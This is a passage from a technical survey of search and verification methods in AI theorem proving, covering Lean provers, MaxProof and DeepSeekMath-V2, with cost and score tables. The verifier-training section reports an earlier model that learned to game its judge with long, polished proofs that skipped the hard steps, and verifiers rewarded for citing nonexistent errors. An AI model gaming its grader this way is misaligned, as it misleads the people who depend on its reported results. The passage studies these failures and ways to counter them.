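Tactic-by-tactic search can do well with enough computation. BFS-Prover solved 70.8% of miniF2F with a budget of up to 2.46 million proposals per problem, and 65.0% with a thirty-second of that budget. Its paper lists DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 at 63.5% with about 205,000 proposals, but each of those could be up to 2,048 tokens long, whereas a tactic is typically a few dozen tokens at most. *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search for LLM Step-Provers* (2025) reports that a later version of BFS-Prover reached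 95.1%, so miniF2F is now too easy to separate the best systems.

### What the strongest Lean systems do now

Later systems often check units larger than a tactic and smaller than a proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025) builds proofs from lemmas, which are smaller results that Lean can check separately. To prove 1 + 2 = 3, it could first prove 1 + 1 = 2 and 1 + (1 + 1) = 3, then combine them. A proved lemma can be reused in other attempts. The list of proved and unproved lemmas also gives a measure of progress, but only a rough one, because a true lemma may be useless.

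*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) submits one lemma at a time to Lean and keeps those that Lean accepts. Its developers describe this as more efficient than repeatedly generating the entire proof. The system solved 581 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set from a US undergraduate competition, while its predecessor solved 329. Training and computation also changed, so the gain can't be credited to lemma-by-lemma checking alone.

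The budgets listed on leaderboards are hard to compare because they are in different units. The January 2026 PutnamBench leaderboard in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) gives one system's budget as an average of $68 per problem, Seed-Prover 1.5's as ten days on an H20 graphics processor, and another's as an average of 1,840 attempts. By September, five systems had solved all 672 problems, according to the leaderboard cited in *Numina Fuse* (2026).

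Many of the strongest systems of 2026 are agents that write and repair a proof over many rounds, using Lean as a tool. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests a particularly simple agent. A general language model edits a single Lean file, and Lean compiles it after every edit and returns the errors and open goals. When the model submits the file, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof fails, the model summarises its findings and continues from the same file. With GPT-5.5, h1 solved 670 PutnamBench problems, each in a single run.

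This design checks unfinished work constantly but doesn't rank partial proofs or keep a beam of them. The model decides how much to write between checks and whether to change its approach. Frequent checks are especially useful for long proofs, as in the simple model of stepwise rejection, and one of h1's successful attempts was 7,124 lines long.

h1 also did well against a system with a more elaborate search. Goedel-Architect draws up a plan of lemmas and assigns separate agents to prove them. With DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model in both systems, a single run of h1 solved 598 PutnamBench problems at an estimated $1.08 each. Goedel-Architect solved 597 at $1.47, using four attempts and prose proofs as a starting point. This is a better cost comparison than most, but the systems differ in their tools, prompts and handling of stored text as well as their search. It shows that a fixed search structure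 isn't necessary for a strong result, not that checking after every edit is the most efficient interval.

Other systems search over complete proofs. *Compile to Compress* (2026) describes a search that either writes a new proof or uses the compiler's error messages to repair a failed one. In *Compiler-Guided Adaptive Proof Search with Cross-Model Synergy on Context-Dependent Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model judges whether each repair should replace the current best proof. The system needs this judgement even though the compiler is exact, because one failed proof can be much closer to succeeding than another.

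Lean's guarantee also covers only the statement as written, so checking more steps can't correct a mistake in the statement. When Moalla and colleagues ran h1 on a collection of formalised conjectures, it found a short disproof of the "Poincaré conjecture", which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The disproof was possible because the Lean version had left out a hypothesis.

### Two systems that search over prose proofs

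For prose, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, use one model, MiniMax-M3, to write, check, repair and compare proofs. The search works as follows:

1. The model writes 32 complete proofs and checks each one four times. A proof's score is the lowest of its four marks out of 7.
2. The system picks four high-scoring proofs that don't start too similarly. The model writes two new versions of each, one that repairs the errors in the critique and one that tries a different route.
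3. The model checks the eight new proofs in the same way, and the system adds them to the collection. This repeats for up to ten rounds, or until two proofs have full marks.
4. The four highest-scoring proofs enter a tournament. The model compares them in pairs, with three votes per pair, and the system returns the winner.

DeepSeekMath-V2, by Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, follows a similar plan on a much larger scale. In each round, it takes the 64 highest-scoring proofs, pairs each with eight critiques and writes a new proof for every pair. The maximum figures below assume that every new proof gets as many checks as the original ones:

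| | MaxProof | DeepSeekMath-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs at the start | 32 | 64 |
| Checks per proof | 4 | 64 |
| New proofs per round | 8 | 512 |
| Maximum rounds | 10 | 16 |
| Maximum proofs | 112 | 8,256 |
| Maximum checks | 448 | 528,384 |
| IMO 2025 score | 35 of 42 | 35 of 42 |

Both systems solved the first five IMO problems and failed on the sixth. Their limits on the number of checks differ by a factor of more than 1,000, but DeepSeekMath-V2 stops once a proof passes all 64 checks, so it may have used far fewer than its limit. The models also differ, and neither paper gives the total computation for its contest run. DeepSeekMath-V2 also scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90.

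Both systems are whole-solution methods with step-level criticism. The verifier reads the steps of the argument and lists the errors it finds, but the system doesn't act until the proof is complete. A repair can keep the sound parts of the old proof, although the model still writes out a full new one.

### Training a verifier that is hard to fool

Chen and colleagues designed their training to avoid false acceptances because an earlier model had learned to write long, neatly formatted arguments that skipped the hard parts. A single judge had scored that model's proofs during training. When a stricter judge with a reference solution checked 30 proofs that had received perfect scores, it accepted only 17% as correct. For M3, the researchers had three judges score each training proof and used the lowest score, because a false acceptance teaches the model to repeat the mistake, while a false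 rejection loses only one proof among many. They then trained M3 to reproduce the strictest judge's critiques.

A strict judge can be right to reject a proof and still criticize it falsely. In one of the paper's examples, the earlier model's proof relied on an unproven claim that a certain sequence of coin moves was possible in a 2010 IMO problem. The stricter judge rightly rejected the proof, but its critique also gave "impossible" as the correct answer, citing a weighted sum that supposedly never changes modulo 2011. A move from the first box changes that sum by 3, and the correct answer is "possible". A repair based on this critique would have pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

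A verifier rewarded only for matching experts' scores can get full reward while reporting errors that don't exist. To address this, Shao and colleagues trained a second model to judge whether the errors a verifier lists are real and justify its score, and added that judgment to the verifier's reward. They call this meta-verification. The average quality of the verifier's critiques, as rated by the second model, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were no less accurate.

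Repeating a check can catch errors that a single check would miss. Suppose one check detects a subtle flaw 10% of the time. If checks are independent, four of them miss it 66% of the time and 64 miss it only 0.1% of the time. But if each check also has a 2% chance of rejecting a sound proof, that proof passes all 64 only 27% of the time. More checks don't help if the model can't recognise the flaw at all. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports such a case from Nvidia's Nemotron system, which received 30 of 42 points from the official graders at IMO 2026. A separate jury of models made the same error as the system's own verifier. The paper attributes this to a blind spot common to model-based verification.

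### Where MaxProof's gains came from

MaxProof raised M3's score from 27 to 35 on IMO 2025 and from 26 to 36 on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). The paper credits the whole search and says that simply sampling 32 proofs would have gained far less than 10 points, but it doesn't test this. Its round-by-round scores allow a rough check:

| Points out of 42 | IMO 2025 | USAMO 2026 |
|---|---|---|
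| One proof per problem | 27 | 26 |
| Best of the first 32 proofs, chosen in hindsight | 24 | 36 |
| Best proof after all rounds, chosen in hindsight | 35 | 40 |
| Proof that MaxProof chose | 35 | 36 |

On the USAMO, the first 32 proofs already included ones worth 36 points, the same as the final result. Repair later improved the best proof of problem 2 from 2 points to 6, but the tournament picked a 2-point proof because the model preferred its style. An ideal selector could therefore have matched MaxProof's score without any repairs. (A note in the paper contradicts the table for one problem, dating its first full-mark proof to round 4.)

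Repair appears to have been essential on the IMO, where the best available total rose by 11 points. In problem 1, the best initial proof scored 1 point, and repairs to a poorly justified induction step eventually earned full marks. The initial total of 24 is oddly lower than the score for a single proof per problem, so the two rows probably come from different graders or scoring rules.

It is also unclear whether the verifier saw reference solutions in the contest runs. The algorithm gives it only the problem and the proof, but the published prompt template also has a place for a reference solution. If it did see them, the scores would overstate how well MaxProof can solve new problems. Experts did confirm that the final proofs with full marks were correct.

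The tournament's failure on problem 2 shows that selection can limit results even after extensive checking. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) proposes a way to select from larger collections of proofs. Comparing every pair among 256 proofs takes 32,640 comparisons, and judging each proof 32 times takes 8,192 calls. A knockout tournament can reduce the 256 proofs to 16 in 240 comparisons, and judging each of those 16 proofs 32 times then takes 512 calls. On USAMO 2025 problems, this combination selected a correct proof half the time.

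### Would checking earlier have cost less?

MaxProof and DeepSeekMath-V2 show that searching over complete prose proofs can work at a high level. Neither paper tests checking each paragraph, so they don't show that doing so would have taken more effort or produced worse proofs.

Checking the visible paragraphs early may also save little when most of the text is hidden reasoning. In the coin problem, the earlier MiniMax model wrote 113,831 characters of hidden reasoning and then a proof of 5,255 characters.
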